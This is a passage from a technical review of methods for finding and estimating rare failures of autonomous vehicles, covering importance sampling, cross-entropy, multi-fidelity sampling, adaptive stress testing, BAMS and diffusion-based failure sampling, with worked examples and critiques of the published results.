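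The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight. If the sampling distribution makes a failing scenario ten times as probable as it is in operation, that failure counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero for every failing scenario that can occur. This means that over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the estimates average out to the true failure rate.

The ideal sampling distribution contains only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in operation:

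$$q^{*}(x)=\frac{\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,p(x)}{P}$$

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) proves that a single run gives the exact failure rate P if scenarios are drawn from their operating distribution restricted to failures, because every weight then equals P. Nobody can use this restricted distribution directly, because writing it down requires knowing P and which scenarios fail. The methods below all try to approximate it. The distribution also matters to a team looking for likely failures, because its peak is the most likely failure.

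### Unbiased but usually too low

Suppose two groups of scenarios fail, and the testers discovered group A early and concentrated on it.

| Group | Probability in operation | Share of draws | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fails | 0.001 | 80% | 0.00125 |
| B, fails | 0.002 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Everything else, passes | 0.997 | 19.9% | counts as zero |

The true failure rate is 0.003. With 100 runs, the testers have a 90% chance of drawing nothing from group B. In that case they see about 80 failures, all from group A, and estimate a failure rate of about 0.001, a third of the true value. In most of the remaining cases they draw one scenario from group B, which adds 2/100 to the estimate and brings it to about 0.021, seven times the true value. The estimates average 0.003, so the estimator is unbiased, but almost none of them is close to the true value.

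The testers also get no warning when they miss group B. All their failures then have the same small weight, so the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0009 to 0.0011. The true standard error over many repetitions is 0.0063, slightly larger than the 0.0055 they would get from 100 random runs. If the two groups contain the same number of scenarios, testers who miss group B also miss the most likely failures.

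A common safeguard is to draw a share η of the scenarios from p(x) itself. No weight can then exceed 1/η, and the variance is at most about 1/η times that of random testing. The runs may still miss group B. With η at 10%, only about ten of the 100 runs come from p(x), and the chance that any of them falls in group B is 2%. Renganathan and Booth start with a share of 30% and reduce it slowly enough that an endless search would reach every failure region, but that guarantee is of little use to a team with 50 runs.

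### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns q(x) in rounds. The testers choose a family of distributions, such as the normal ones, and look for the member closest to the ideal distribution:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current distribution, starting with p(x), and run them.
2. Keep the most dangerous ones, such as the worst 5 of 20. Early batches may contain no failures, so near misses have to serve instead.
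3. Fit a new distribution to the scenarios kept, giving each one the weight p(x)/q(x).
4. Repeat, then use the final distribution to estimate the failure rate.

The name comes from the measure of closeness in step 3, which is the average of −log q(x) over the failures that would occur in operation. For a normal distribution, the best fit has the weighted mean and variance of the scenarios kept.

The method tends to concentrate on a few failure regions and miss the others. Suppose the car fails for very slow pedestrians and for very fast ones, and the five worst runs in the first batch have walking speeds of 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 m/s. The fitted normal distribution has a mean of 0.79 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.07. A pedestrian at 2.3 m/s is more than 20 standard deviations away, so the testers will almost certainly never draw one. If the worst five were instead three pedestrians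 at 0.8 m/s and two at 2.2, the mean would be 1.36 m/s, and many of the next runs would go to pedestrians at ordinary speeds, whom the car handles well. A mixture of several normal distributions can cover both groups, but the testers have to guess how many groups there are.

Sinha and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared the method with their own at Waymo. The method's third batch was much more dangerous than its first, with the average time to collision down from 6.55 to 2.20, but they found only about 10% of the failures with the resulting distribution. Their set-up was hard for the method. They described each scenario with 12 numbers, so they had to fit 12 means and 12 variances to five runs. With a failure rate of 1%, a first batch of 20 random runs also has an 82% chance of containing no failures.

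### Letting the cheap simulator shape the sampling

Multi-fidelity importance sampling uses the fast simulator to build the sampling distribution and the accurate one to determine which scenarios fail. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, describe the standard procedure. Testers run many scenarios in the fast simulator, fit a mixture of normal distributions to those that fail, and run new scenarios drawn from this mixture in the accurate simulator. Only the accurate simulator's results enter the estimator, so errors in the fast simulator make the estimate less precise but not biased, as long as the mixture gives some probability to every scenario that can occur.

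The loss of precision can be severe. In the earlier example with 10,000 scenarios, 80 of the 575 flagged scenarios and 20 of the 9,425 that passed were real failures. Suppose the testers choose what share of the accurate runs to use on flagged scenarios, and pick scenarios at random within each set.

| Share of runs on flagged scenarios | Failures found per 100 runs | Variance of the estimate, relative to random testing |
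|---|---|---|
| 5.75% (the share in random testing) | 1.0 | 1 |
| 33% | 4.7 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 1.95 |
| 100% | 13.9 | biased: the estimate averages 0.8% instead of 1% |

To estimate the failure rate as precisely as possible, the testers should use two-thirds of their runs on scenarios that the cheap simulator passed. Failures are rare in that set, but each one has a large weight in the estimate. To find failures, they should use nearly all their runs on the scenarios that the cheap simulator flagged. With 90% of the runs there, they find more than twelve times as many failures as random testing does but get a worse estimate of the rate.

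Missed failures also reduce the estimate's precision far more than false alarms do. If the low-fidelity simulator flagged all 100 failures and also 495 safe scenarios, testers could sample only from the flagged set, and the variance would be 20 times lower than with random testing. If it missed a fifth of the failures, the variance would be at most 2.4 times lower.

Chaudhuri and Willcox compare this approach with control variates, the correction technique that Parashar and colleagues apply to predicted scores. They recommend control variates when the faster model is accurate everywhere, and importance sampling when a small region contributes most of the result. The example fits that advice because the two simulators' pass-or-fail results have a correlation of only 0.32, so a control variate could reduce the variance by at most 10%, even with unlimited runs of the faster simulator.

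A multi-fidelity cross-entropy method refines the sampling distribution in low-fidelity models first, so the search doesn't have to cover the whole space with the accurate one. Reusing an old sampling distribution for a slightly changed design also saves simulation. Testers could do the same with a new software release. The estimate would stay unbiased if they kept drawing a share of the samples from p(x), but a failure introduced by the update could have a large weight and be easy to miss.

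### Two recent methods

Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, avoid a hard division between flagged and passed scenarios. Their sampling distribution is

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,\exp\!\big(-\ell\,\tanh(f_{\text{cheap}}(x)-\gamma)\big)$$

The function tanh maps the low-fidelity model's safety margin into the range from −1 to 1, and ℓ sets how much the margin matters. With ℓ = 3.26, the value Cheng and Doostan chose in one test, a clear failure in the low-fidelity model is up to 680 times as likely to be drawn, relative to its operating probability, as a clear pass. No scenario has a probability of zero, so the estimator remains unbiased. Failures that the low-fidelity model misses can still increase the variance, because the upper bound on it multiplies the total probability of these missed failures by e^ℓ − 1, which is about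 25 here.

The method samples from this distribution with a Langevin algorithm, which moves from scenario to scenario by taking small random steps that tend towards higher values of q(x). The algorithm needs the slope of the fast model's score, which a driving simulator does not usually supply. It also needs around a million evaluations of that model, which would take 174 days at 15 seconds each, the speed of the faster driving simulators described earlier. The method therefore suits fast models that are formulas or neural networks.

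In a test with a formula for water flow through a borehole, the failure rate from the fast approximate model was wrong by 36%. Cheng and Doostan reduced the error to 1%, compared with about 10% for random testing. Random testing needs roughly 10,000 accurate runs to reach that 10%, so the result is weak evidence of how well their method works with far fewer runs. In a heat-flow problem with 400 variables, where they used fewer than 100 accurate runs, the error fell from 85% to 65%. In an artificial problem with 1,000 variables, it fell further, from 64% to about 20%, but the estimate had a bias of 2%, which they attribute to imperfect sampling by the Langevin algorithm. All their tests had failure rates of about 1 to 5%, and none involved an autonomous system.

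Renganathan and Booth's method needs far fewer accurate runs and uses a Gaussian process as its fast model. After each batch of five runs, it refits the model and calculates every scenario's chance of failure. It then builds a sampling distribution roughly proportional to p(x) times that chance and draws the next batch from it. Every accurate run both trains the model and counts toward the failure-rate estimate, whereas many earlier methods used separate runs for the two purposes.

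For a loaded beam that fails 35 times in 100,000, their estimate was accurate after about 75 runs. For a rotating shaft that fails about 5 times in a million, the estimate was accurate after fewer than 100. Random testing would need about 290,000 runs for the beam and 21 million for the shaft to reach a standard error of 10% of the failure rate. Both are favourable cases, because simple engineering formulas with four or five variables determine whether they fail.

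The final estimate combines the failure rate predicted by the model with a correction based on the accurate runs where the model's prediction was wrong. In a repeatable simulator, a Gaussian process passes exactly through the runs used to fit it, so its predictions for those runs are never wrong. As the method is written, only the latest batch of five runs can contribute to the correction. The estimate is therefore almost entirely the model's prediction, and the correction does little to fix it if the model has missed a failure region.

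### Sampling from a learned adversary

The neural network in adaptive stress testing already outputs a probability for each disturbance in each state, so testers can use it as a sampling distribution. The weight of a run is then the product of the ratios at its steps:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(x_t\mid s_t)}{q(x_t\mid s_t)}$$

The system and the simulator behave the same way under both distributions, so their behaviour cancels out and the testers need to know only the probabilities of the disturbances.

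The three-step crossing described earlier has two failing paths, "walk, walk, run" with probability 0.0162 and "walk, pause, pause" with probability 0.0058, so the failure rate is 0.0220. An ideal adversary always walks at the first step. At the second step, it walks with probability 74% and pauses with probability 26%. At the third step, it runs if it has just walked and pauses if it has just paused. Every run then fails and has a weight of 0.0220, so one run gives the exact failure rate.

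An adversary trained only to maximise the stress-testing reward would choose "walk, walk, run" every time. Using it as the sampling distribution would give an estimate of 0.0162 in every run, which is 26% too low, with no variation between runs to reveal the error. The adversary has to learn to produce all the failures in proportion to their probability, which requires a different training objective.

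*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes such a training method, called SPAIS. Two small neural networks take the current state and output the mean and spread of a normal distribution over disturbances. Before training, this distribution matches the operating one. The algorithm keeps a set of example runs and repeats the following steps:

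1. Simulate a new run for each example, using the current networks.
2. Replace the old example with the new run with probability min(1, w′/w), where w and w′ are the weights of the old and new runs. These weights include a factor that is close to one for failures and falls towards zero for runs that pass comfortably.
3. Retrain the networks so that the disturbances in the example runs become more probable.

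The gradual factor in step 2 lets near misses guide the training before there are any failures. SPAIS then estimates the failure rate from all the runs, including those it rejected as training examples.

Because the distribution depends on the state, it can cover failures that a single normal distribution over the whole sequence would miss. In one test, random torques acted on a pendulum that a controller was trying to keep upright. The networks learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so their runs included falls to both sides. In 200 random runs, there were no falls.

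Over a long run, small mismatches at each step can make the weights too unreliable to estimate the failure rate well, even when the adversary reliably causes failures. Suppose the logarithm of each step's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is independent of the other steps. After 50 steps, the logarithm of the run's weight has a standard deviation of 2.1, and 100 failing runs provide about as much information on the failure rate as one run from an ideal distribution.

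### How BAMS chooses its runs

Sinha and colleagues built Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS) to both find likely new failures and estimate the failure rate. They tested it on the 44,911 logged driving segments mentioned at the start. A neural network condensed each segment into 512 numbers, and a second network reduced these to 12.

Each segment came with 32 rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the same scene. The segment's safety score was the 25th percentile of the rollouts' smallest times to collision, so about eight of the 32 rollouts had a time at or below the score. Sinha and colleagues set the failure threshold at 0.43, which made 1% of the segments, about 449, failures.

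The accurate result uses all 32 rollouts and costs one unit. The cheap result uses five, chosen at random, and costs 5/32 of a unit. BAMS has 50 units for the search and spends them in three batches:

1. Spend 20 units on randomly chosen segments.
2. Fit the two-simulator Gaussian process described earlier, and calculate the failure chance c(x) of every segment.
3. For each possible run, calculate how much it would be expected to reduce the average of c(1 − c) over all 44,911 segments. Divide this by the cost of the run.
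4. Select the run with the highest result. Select the next one in the same way, assuming the first will take place, until the batch has used 15 units.
5. Carry out the batch, refit the model, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for a second batch of 15 units.

The quantity c(1 − c), which Moss and colleagues also use in boundary refinement, is largest when the failure chance c is 50%. Its average over the segments is an upper limit on the variance of the model's failure-rate estimate, and is much quicker to compute than the variance itself. BAMS can calculate the expected reduction in advance because the uncertainty left in a Gaussian process depends on which scenarios the testers run, not on the results.

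BAMS accounts for likelihood by averaging uncertainty over all segments, so common kinds of segment count for more. Suppose 1,000 similar segments each have a 10% chance of failure, and ten unusual ones each have a 50% chance. The uncertainty, c(1 − c), adds up to 90 in the large group and 2.5 in the small one. An accurate run that removes a tenth of the large group's uncertainty reduces the total by 9, which is more than removing all the uncertainty about the ten unusual segments would. If a less accurate run on the large group achieves 30% as much, it reduces the total by 2.7 for 5/32 of a unit, or about 17 per unit, so BAMS chooses the less accurate run.

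This rule prioritizes groups by uncertainty rather than by likelihood of failure. When the model predicts with near certainty that a group will fail, c(1 − c) is close to zero, so BAMS gives the group's members low priority.

Comparing every candidate with all 44,911 segments takes a lot of computation. BAMS therefore divides the segments into six clusters, calculates the reductions within each cluster, and merges the resulting candidate lists. This made selection 17 times faster and kept recall competitive.

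### Where the failures come from

The published results come from a sampling step after the search. Sinha and colleagues drew 2,246 segments, with probabilities proportional to the failure chance raised to the power 2.5, and evaluated them with all 32 rollouts. BAMS therefore used the equivalent of 2,296 accurate runs, 2% of them in the search. The baselines were given the same number of final draws.

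Recall is the share of the 449 failures that appear among the segments drawn. Relative variance is the variance of the failure-rate estimate divided by the square of the true rate.

| Method | Recall | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 0.511 | 0.0085 |
| BAMS with accurate runs only | 0.388 | 0.0097 |
| Gaussian process, random choice of cheap and accurate runs | 0.460 | 0.0143 |
| Gaussian process, random choice of accurate runs | 0.368 | 0.0570 |
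| Gaussian process, runs chosen by difficulty score | 0.315 | 0.0367 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.096 | 0.0443 |
| Importance sampling by difficulty score | 0.051 | 0.0540 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.048 | 0.1350 |

A separate model computes the difficulty score by predicting how hard a segment is, based on simulations with other versions of the driving software. Monte Carlo is random testing, which finds about 5% of the failures because it tests 2,246 segments, or 5% of the list. BAMS found about 230 failures, more than ten times the 22 from random testing.

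Most of this gain comes from having a model at all. Fitting a Gaussian process to 50 randomly chosen accurate runs raised recall from 0.048 to 0.368, and choosing those runs by the BAMS rule added only 0.020. With both levels available, random choice reached a recall of 0.460, and the BAMS rule added 0.051. The rule is designed to improve the failure-rate estimate, and it made a much bigger difference there. With accurate runs only, it reduced the estimate's relative variance by a factor of almost six.

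The five-rollout level is also an unusually safe approximation. It uses the same simulator as the 32-rollout level, so its score is noisier, but it cannot miss a whole class of failures the way a simulator without perception does. The 50 units amount to 1,600 rollouts, enough to test 50 segments with 32 rollouts each or 320 segments with five each. The gain from the five-rollout level therefore shows the value of testing more scenarios with fewer repeats, but it is weak evidence that BAMS would cope with a simulator that is systematically wrong.

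A team that mainly wants to find failures could do better with the same model. When Sinha and colleagues ranked the segments by their chance of failure, the top 2,246 included 80% of all failures, or about 360. The random draws used for the unbiased estimate found 230, about 130 fewer. A compromise is to run all of the highest-ranked segments and use the rest of the budget for random draws from the other segments. The testers then know the failure rate of the top group exactly, and the combined estimate is still unbiased.

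Because all the segments have equal weight, a recall of 51% also means the failures found account for 51% of the failure rate. For the same reason, the experiment can't test whether BAMS finds the most likely failure.

### The variance claims

According to the abstract, the variance of the BAMS estimate is 15 times lower than that of Monte Carlo and 6 times lower than that of importance sampling. Both comparisons use weak baselines. For K runs chosen uniformly at random, the relative variance is

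$$\frac{1-P}{K\,P}=\frac{0.99}{2246\times 0.01}=0.044$$

The reported Monte Carlo figure is 0.135, three times as high. Its standard error is 0.029, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Sinha and colleagues write that the Monte Carlo baseline samples by random scores, which suggests that some segments were arbitrarily more likely to be drawn than others. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of drawing a segment was proportional to its score, the relative variance would typically be about 0.15, close to the reported value. However, Sinha and colleagues don't specify how they generated or used the scores. The figure for their artificial test problem is also higher than expected, 7.1 instead of 1.0, and evenly spread scores would explain that less well.

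The BAMS variance is about 5 times lower than the textbook value, not 15 times. The importance sampling baseline has a relative variance of 0.054, which makes it less precise than ordinary random testing, so the factor of 6 also overstates the benefit.

A fivefold reduction is still useful because it lowers the standard error from 21% of the failure rate to 9%. Random testing would need about 11,600 accurate runs to match that, or about 9,200 if the testers never drew the same segment twice. Multilevel splitting approaches rare failures in stages by keeping the most dangerous runs and creating variations of them. Sinha and colleagues calculated that it would need at least 2,973 runs for the same precision, 30% more than BAMS, but they did not run that comparison.

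The variance measured for BAMS may be somewhat too low. With a power of 2.5, a failing segment with an estimated failure chance of 1% is about 18,000 times less likely to be drawn than one with a chance of 50%. Such a segment has a very large weight when it is drawn, but the experiment measured the variance from 200 repeated draws for each search, which could all have missed it. Sinha and colleagues also chose the power by comparing variance and recall across different values, and chose the number of clusters and the number of rollouts (five) by comparing recall. They appear to have made these choices on the same 44,911 segments, whose true results they already had. A team with a new log would have to fix all three settings before knowing which segments fail.

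## What the comparisons between methods show

Rankings of methods often change with the measure. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, for example, BAMS on accurate runs alone gave a more precise failure rate than a random mixture of accurate runs and faster, less accurate ones, but the mixture found more failures. Published comparisons use about six measures, and few papers report all of them.

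### One example with two winners

Suppose a car's braking system fails in 12 scenarios. In two of them, a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van, and each has a probability of 40 in a million. In the other ten, a pedestrian sprints into the road, and each has a probability of 1 in a million, so the total failure rate is 90 in a million. Two methods get 20 accurate runs each. Method A confirms eight sprinter failures, the first on run 2. Method B confirms one van failure and one sprinter failure, the first on run 9.

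| Measure | Definition | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failures per unit cost | Failures seen in the accurate simulator, divided by total cost | 0.4 per run | 0.1 per run |
| Time to first failure | Cost up to the first confirmed failure | 2 runs | 9 runs |
| Recall | Share of all true failures found | 67% | 17% |
| Variety | Number of kinds of failure found | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
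| Likelihood of the best failure | Highest p(x) among confirmed failures | 1 in a million | 40 in a million |

Method A finds four times as many failures as Method B, but Method B finds one that is 40 times as likely. If engineers repair exactly the scenarios each method found, the failure rate falls from 90 in a million to 82 with A and to 49 with B.

The sixth measure is the variance of the failure-rate estimate, meaning how much the estimate would change if testers repeated the whole procedure. It applies only to methods that produce such an estimate.

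Zhao and colleagues score testing by the failure rate that remains after repair. Suppose one fault causes failures at a rate P, and each test has a probability d of exposing it. After t tests and a perfect repair of anything found, the expected failure rate is

$$P\,(1-d)^{t}$$

Random testing triggers a fault as often as real driving does, so deliberate testing is more likely to find the fault only if its runs trigger it more often. Suppose testers divide 1,000 runs equally among 50 kinds of situation, and a fault appears in 1% of the runs of one kind. They have an 82% chance of missing it. If that kind makes up 10% of real driving, random testing has only a 37% chance of missing it. If that kind makes up 0.1%, random testing has a 99% chance of missing it, so equal division is more likely to find it, but fixing the fault then prevents only about one failure per 100,000 runs in real driving.

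Time to first failure can be similarly misleading. In Koren and colleagues' rounding study, the faster version of the backward algorithm stopped at a much less likely failure.

Sorokin and colleagues measured variety by coverage, the share of failure groups a method reached, and by entropy, how evenly its failures were spread. In pedestrian braking, SimFusion had the best coverage but the lowest entropy (43%), while the surrogate-assisted search had the worst coverage but the highest entropy (91%). These figures are consistent only if entropy measures evenness among the groups a method reached, leaving out those it missed. If there are 20 groups, a method that finds 50 failures in each of two groups then has an entropy of 100%, while one that finds 81 failures in one group and one in each of the other 19 has an entropy of 35%. Coverage is therefore the better measure for a team that wants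 to find new kinds of failure.

Measuring recall requires a list of all the true failures, or a large random sample of them, which is rarely practical to collect with an accurate simulator. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues spent three weeks on a computer cluster collecting failures by random testing at a simple simulated intersection (*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). In the hardest of their four scenarios, 707 million runs produced 1,028 failures. Published recall figures therefore come mostly from fast simulators or from logs that somebody has already run in full.

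The choice of reference model can also change which method does best. In the genetic circuit study, Flynn had language models propose designs and selected among them using the score that takes less compute. With more rounds, the gap between the chosen designs and the best grew from 0.56 to 0.67 of the possible range on one reference model and shrank from 0.31 to 0.20 on another, even though the proposals and selections were identical.

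### What a confirmed failure costs

Many papers count only the accurate runs made during the search. A full account also includes cheap runs, the paired runs that train a model, the time to fit it, and the accurate runs that confirm reported failures:

$$\frac{C_{\text{accurate}}+C_{\text{cheap}}+C_{\text{confirm}}+C_{\text{fit}}+C_{\text{pairs}}/m}{\text{number of confirmed failures}}$$

Here m is the number of searches that reuse the same pairs. Suppose direct testing takes 200 accurate runs to find 20 failures, or 10 runs each. A method with two simulators also confirms 20, at these costs:

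| Item | Cost in accurate runs | Running total per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 accurate runs during the search | 80 | 4.0 |
| 200 cheap runs, each four times faster | 50 | 6.5 |
| 20 confirmation runs | 20 | 7.5 |
| Model fitting | 5 | 7.8 |
| 100 paired training runs | 125 | 14.0 |

When the pairs are counted, the two-simulator method needs 40% more simulation than direct testing. It appears to need less if the pairs are left out, but it actually needs less only when at least three searches share them.

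SimFusion's braking result also reverses when the time spent collecting the pairs is counted against a single search. Based on the published failure counts, testers could add 6.7 hours to each braking search and 10.3 hours to each lane-change search, but only 57 minutes to each cut-in search, before accurate-only testing became more efficient. Collecting the braking pairs took 7.4 hours. Sorokin and colleagues don't give the time for the cut-in pairs, but if it was about the same, they would have needed eight cut-in searches, rather than the six they ran, to make up for it.

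The SimFusion timings also leave out the time needed to confirm failures in the accurate simulator. A braking search included about 168 tests in the less accurate simulator, so rerunning all of them would have added at most 1.4 hours. Even with that time included, SimFusion would still beat accurate-only testing in braking if the pairs were spread over two or more searches.

Flynn counted training runs against the same budget as the search. For one reference model, the 64 runs needed to learn a correction required twice the whole budget, so Flynn recorded the 160 trials with that model as infeasible instead of scoring them. Shahrooei and colleagues choose between simulators using estimates of the resources each one needs, and they warn that inaccurate estimates can make their search less effective.

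### A commercial truck planner

Most of the experiments so far used simple or academic driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test on a commercial autonomous truck. Three of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that also supported the research. The main test is a highway cut-in, in which another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while random errors distort the position at which the truck perceives it. A collision counts as a failure.

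The errors at each time step follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation is 0.02x + 1 along the road and 0.00625y + 0.2 across it, where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle. At x = 50 and y = 4, the standard deviations are 2 and 0.225. Warner and colleagues treat these values as the largest errors a safety specification would permit, and argue that a sensor within the specification should be at least as safe. They did not measure the values on a real sensor.

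That argument is weaker for errors that persist. The model treats each error as independent of the one before, so fifty errors in a row to the left have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵, although a badly aligned sensor could produce them on every trip. In this study, "likely" means likely under the specification, and the probabilities on the road may differ a good deal.

Warner and colleagues compared random testing with two searches, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. Their version of adaptive stress testing rewards the log-likelihood of each error and penalises a run that ends without a collision by 5,000 plus 1,000 times the smallest gap.

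### How diffusion-based failure sampling works

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced the method, known as DiFS. It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to generate whole sequences of disturbances. Training starts by gradually adding noise to known sequences. At step k, the noisier version is a draw from

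$$x_k\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\sqrt{1-\beta_k}\;x_{k-1},\;\beta_k I\right)$$

where βₖ sets how much noise the step adds. After enough steps, nothing of the original sequence remains. The network learns to reverse each step, so it can start from fresh noise and produce a new sequence that resembles the ones it was trained on. It also receives a requested safety score, such as the smallest gap between the vehicles.

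Failures are too rare to supply the training data at the start, so DiFS works towards them in rounds:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from p(x), run them and record each safety score.
2. Set a target score that only the worst runs reach, such as the worst 30%.
3. Train the network on the sequences and their scores.
4. Generate new sequences, requesting scores between the target and the failure threshold. Run them and record the scores they really produce.
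5. Add the results to the data, lower the target to match the worst of the new runs, and retrain on every stored sequence that meets it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the target reaches the failure threshold.

DiFS uses p(x) only for its first batch of samples and, unlike the cross-entropy method, does not reweight its samples by p(x). Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the final failures occur in realistic proportions.

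Delecki and colleagues compared methods on five problems, using a large random sample of true failures as the standard. They measured coverage as the share of true failures that had a generated run close by. In one problem, noise distorts a lunar lander's readings, and the lander misses its landing pad in about one of every 1.8 million random tests. They gave each method the same number of simulations, 100,000 for DiFS on this problem, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

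| Lunar lander | Runs that failed after training | Coverage of true failures |
|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | none |

Adaptive stress testing finds more failures per run than the other methods but has much lower coverage, which is expected because it searches for a single most likely failure. Delecki and colleagues did not report the likelihood of the most likely failure each method found, and adaptive stress testing might have done best on that measure.

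### What the searches found

Random testing of the truck produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, although it took longer than either search, even counting the searches' training time. The failure rate under this noise model is therefore below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. A standard academic driver model collided in 40% of its random tests.

| | Random testing | Adaptive stress testing | DiFS |
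|---|---|---|---|
| Training | none | 1,000 runs, 8.9 hours | 1,000 runs, 13.0 hours |
| Evaluation | 2,000 runs, 26.2 hours | 300 runs, 5.5 hours | 300 runs, 3.9 hours |
| Evaluation runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.0% |
| Average log-likelihood of the collisions | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared impact speed | – | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision, evaluation only | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |
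| Computing cost per collision, training included | – | $0.015 | $0.61 |

The last row also includes the training time and the collisions found during training. DiFS had nine collisions in its 300 evaluation runs, or 3.0%, although Warner and colleagues report 3.1% in their table. The costs assume a cloud machine at $1.20 an hour and exclude staff time.

Adaptive stress testing finds about 43 collisions per dollar of evaluation computing and DiFS finds two, but the DiFS collisions result from much more likely sensor errors. The difference in average log-likelihood corresponds to a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰ in likelihood. That factor is less meaningful than it looks, because each log-likelihood is a sum that stops at the collision, so longer runs have more terms, and the published figures don't include run lengths.

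According to Warner and colleagues, the DiFS collisions were about as likely as sequences from random testing. Nearly all long sequences of random noise have a similar density, including the 2,000 that passed, so this doesn't mean the collisions happen often. The comparison does suggest that a collision can happen without extreme errors. The table gives averages, but a team looking for the most likely failure would also want the highest value.

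Adaptive stress testing was supposed to maximise likelihood. It may have fallen short because it hadn't finished learning, as its average rose from −4,506 during training to −2,870 afterwards. Warner and colleagues also found that its adversary lowered the likelihood of the failures it found by adding unnecessary errors. The errors that caused the collisions pushed the other vehicle's perceived position to the left, but the adversary had first added errors to the right.

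Finding good settings for the adversary took further computation, which isn't included in the computation per collision. Warner and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings for 300 runs each, or 4,500 runs in total. With two of the learning rates, only 3% of the runs ended in a collision. They also don't report repeating the main experiment, and results can vary greatly between repeats. In Delecki and colleagues' test of an F-16 autopilot, adaptive stress testing had an average failure rate of 41% with a spread of 49 percentage points, so it probably learned to cause failures with some random seeds and not with others.

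DiFS was trained on only 1,000 simulations for the truck, because the simulation environment limited the training time. Delecki and colleagues gave it 50,000 to 100,000 per problem. Its 3% failure rate may therefore reflect the limited training more than the planner or the method.

The collisions also differed in how useful they were. In four of the nine that DiFS found, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. It could have stopped in time in the other five, which Warner and colleagues attribute to the planner. Ten more runs were near misses, with a minimum time to collision of less than 1.5 seconds.

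To find common causes, they took 300 failures from adaptive stress testing and applied principal component analysis, which summarises many sequences by a few shared patterns. The failures fell into three groups, and each group's typical error pattern caused collisions again in every scenario they tried. They did not apply this analysis to the DiFS failures or measure how diverse either method's failures were. Their claim that DiFS found more diverse failures on the truck therefore rests mainly on the earlier experiments.

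The study used one simulator throughout, so it can't show how to divide runs between a cheap simulator and an accurate one.

### Three approaches side by side

Part of the difficulty in comparing these methods is that they answer different questions.

| | Shortlist allocation | Adaptive stress testing | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which scenario on this list is the most likely failure? | What is the most likely path to failure from this starting point? | How often will the system fail? |
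| Inputs needed | A list with p(x) for each scenario, and usually cheap results | A simulator that accepts a disturbance at every step, and a probability for each disturbance | p(x), and a sampling distribution with known probabilities |
| Output | Confirmed failures in order of likelihood | A failing path and its likelihood | A failure rate with a margin of error, and the failures drawn |
| Main way of failing | The list leaves out the most likely failure | The search settles on one kind of failure | The draws miss a group of failures, and the estimate comes out too low |
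| Possible guarantee | In a repeatable simulator, the most likely failure on the list, once every likelier scenario has passed | None with a limited number of runs | An unbiased estimate, if every possible failure has some chance of being drawn |

A failing path found by adaptive stress testing is firm evidence that the system can fail in that simulator. If the search finds nothing, the evidence is much weaker, because searches of this type generally can't prove that no failure exists, as Lee and colleagues point out.

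No published study appears to have run all three approaches on the same system with the same budget for accurate simulation. Delecki and colleagues come closest. They used adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, a form of importance sampling, but had only one simulator and no shortlist. Sinha and colleagues compared allocation with importance sampling but did not include adaptive stress testing.

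A small pedestrian-crossing scenario would be enough to compare the methods fairly. If the pedestrian has six possible moves at each of five moments, there are 7,776 sequences. At 30 seconds per sequence, one machine could run them all in the accurate simulator in about 65 hours. The researchers would know every failure, the most likely one and the exact failure rate before the comparison began. Shortlist allocation would treat each sequence as a candidate, while the other two approaches would build or draw sequences step by step from the same probabilities.

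Each method would get the same computing time, equal to perhaps 100, 300 or 1,000 accurate runs. That time would have to cover the method's runs on the faster, less accurate simulator, as well as its paired runs, tuning and confirmation. If the faster simulator were only twice as fast as the accurate one, screening all 7,776 sequences would take as long as nearly 3,900 accurate runs, so the shortlist method would have to screen selectively too. The baselines should include random testing and running the sequences from most to least likely. Researchers would need to fix all settings on one driving system, compare the methods on another with at least 20 repeats, and report all six measures.

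A problem small enough to run in full can't test the main advantage of adaptive stress testing, its ability to search spaces too large to list. A second round could use sequences of 50 steps. Nobody would know the true most likely failure, but the researchers could still compare the most likely confirmed failure from each method and count how many failures each method found that the others missed.
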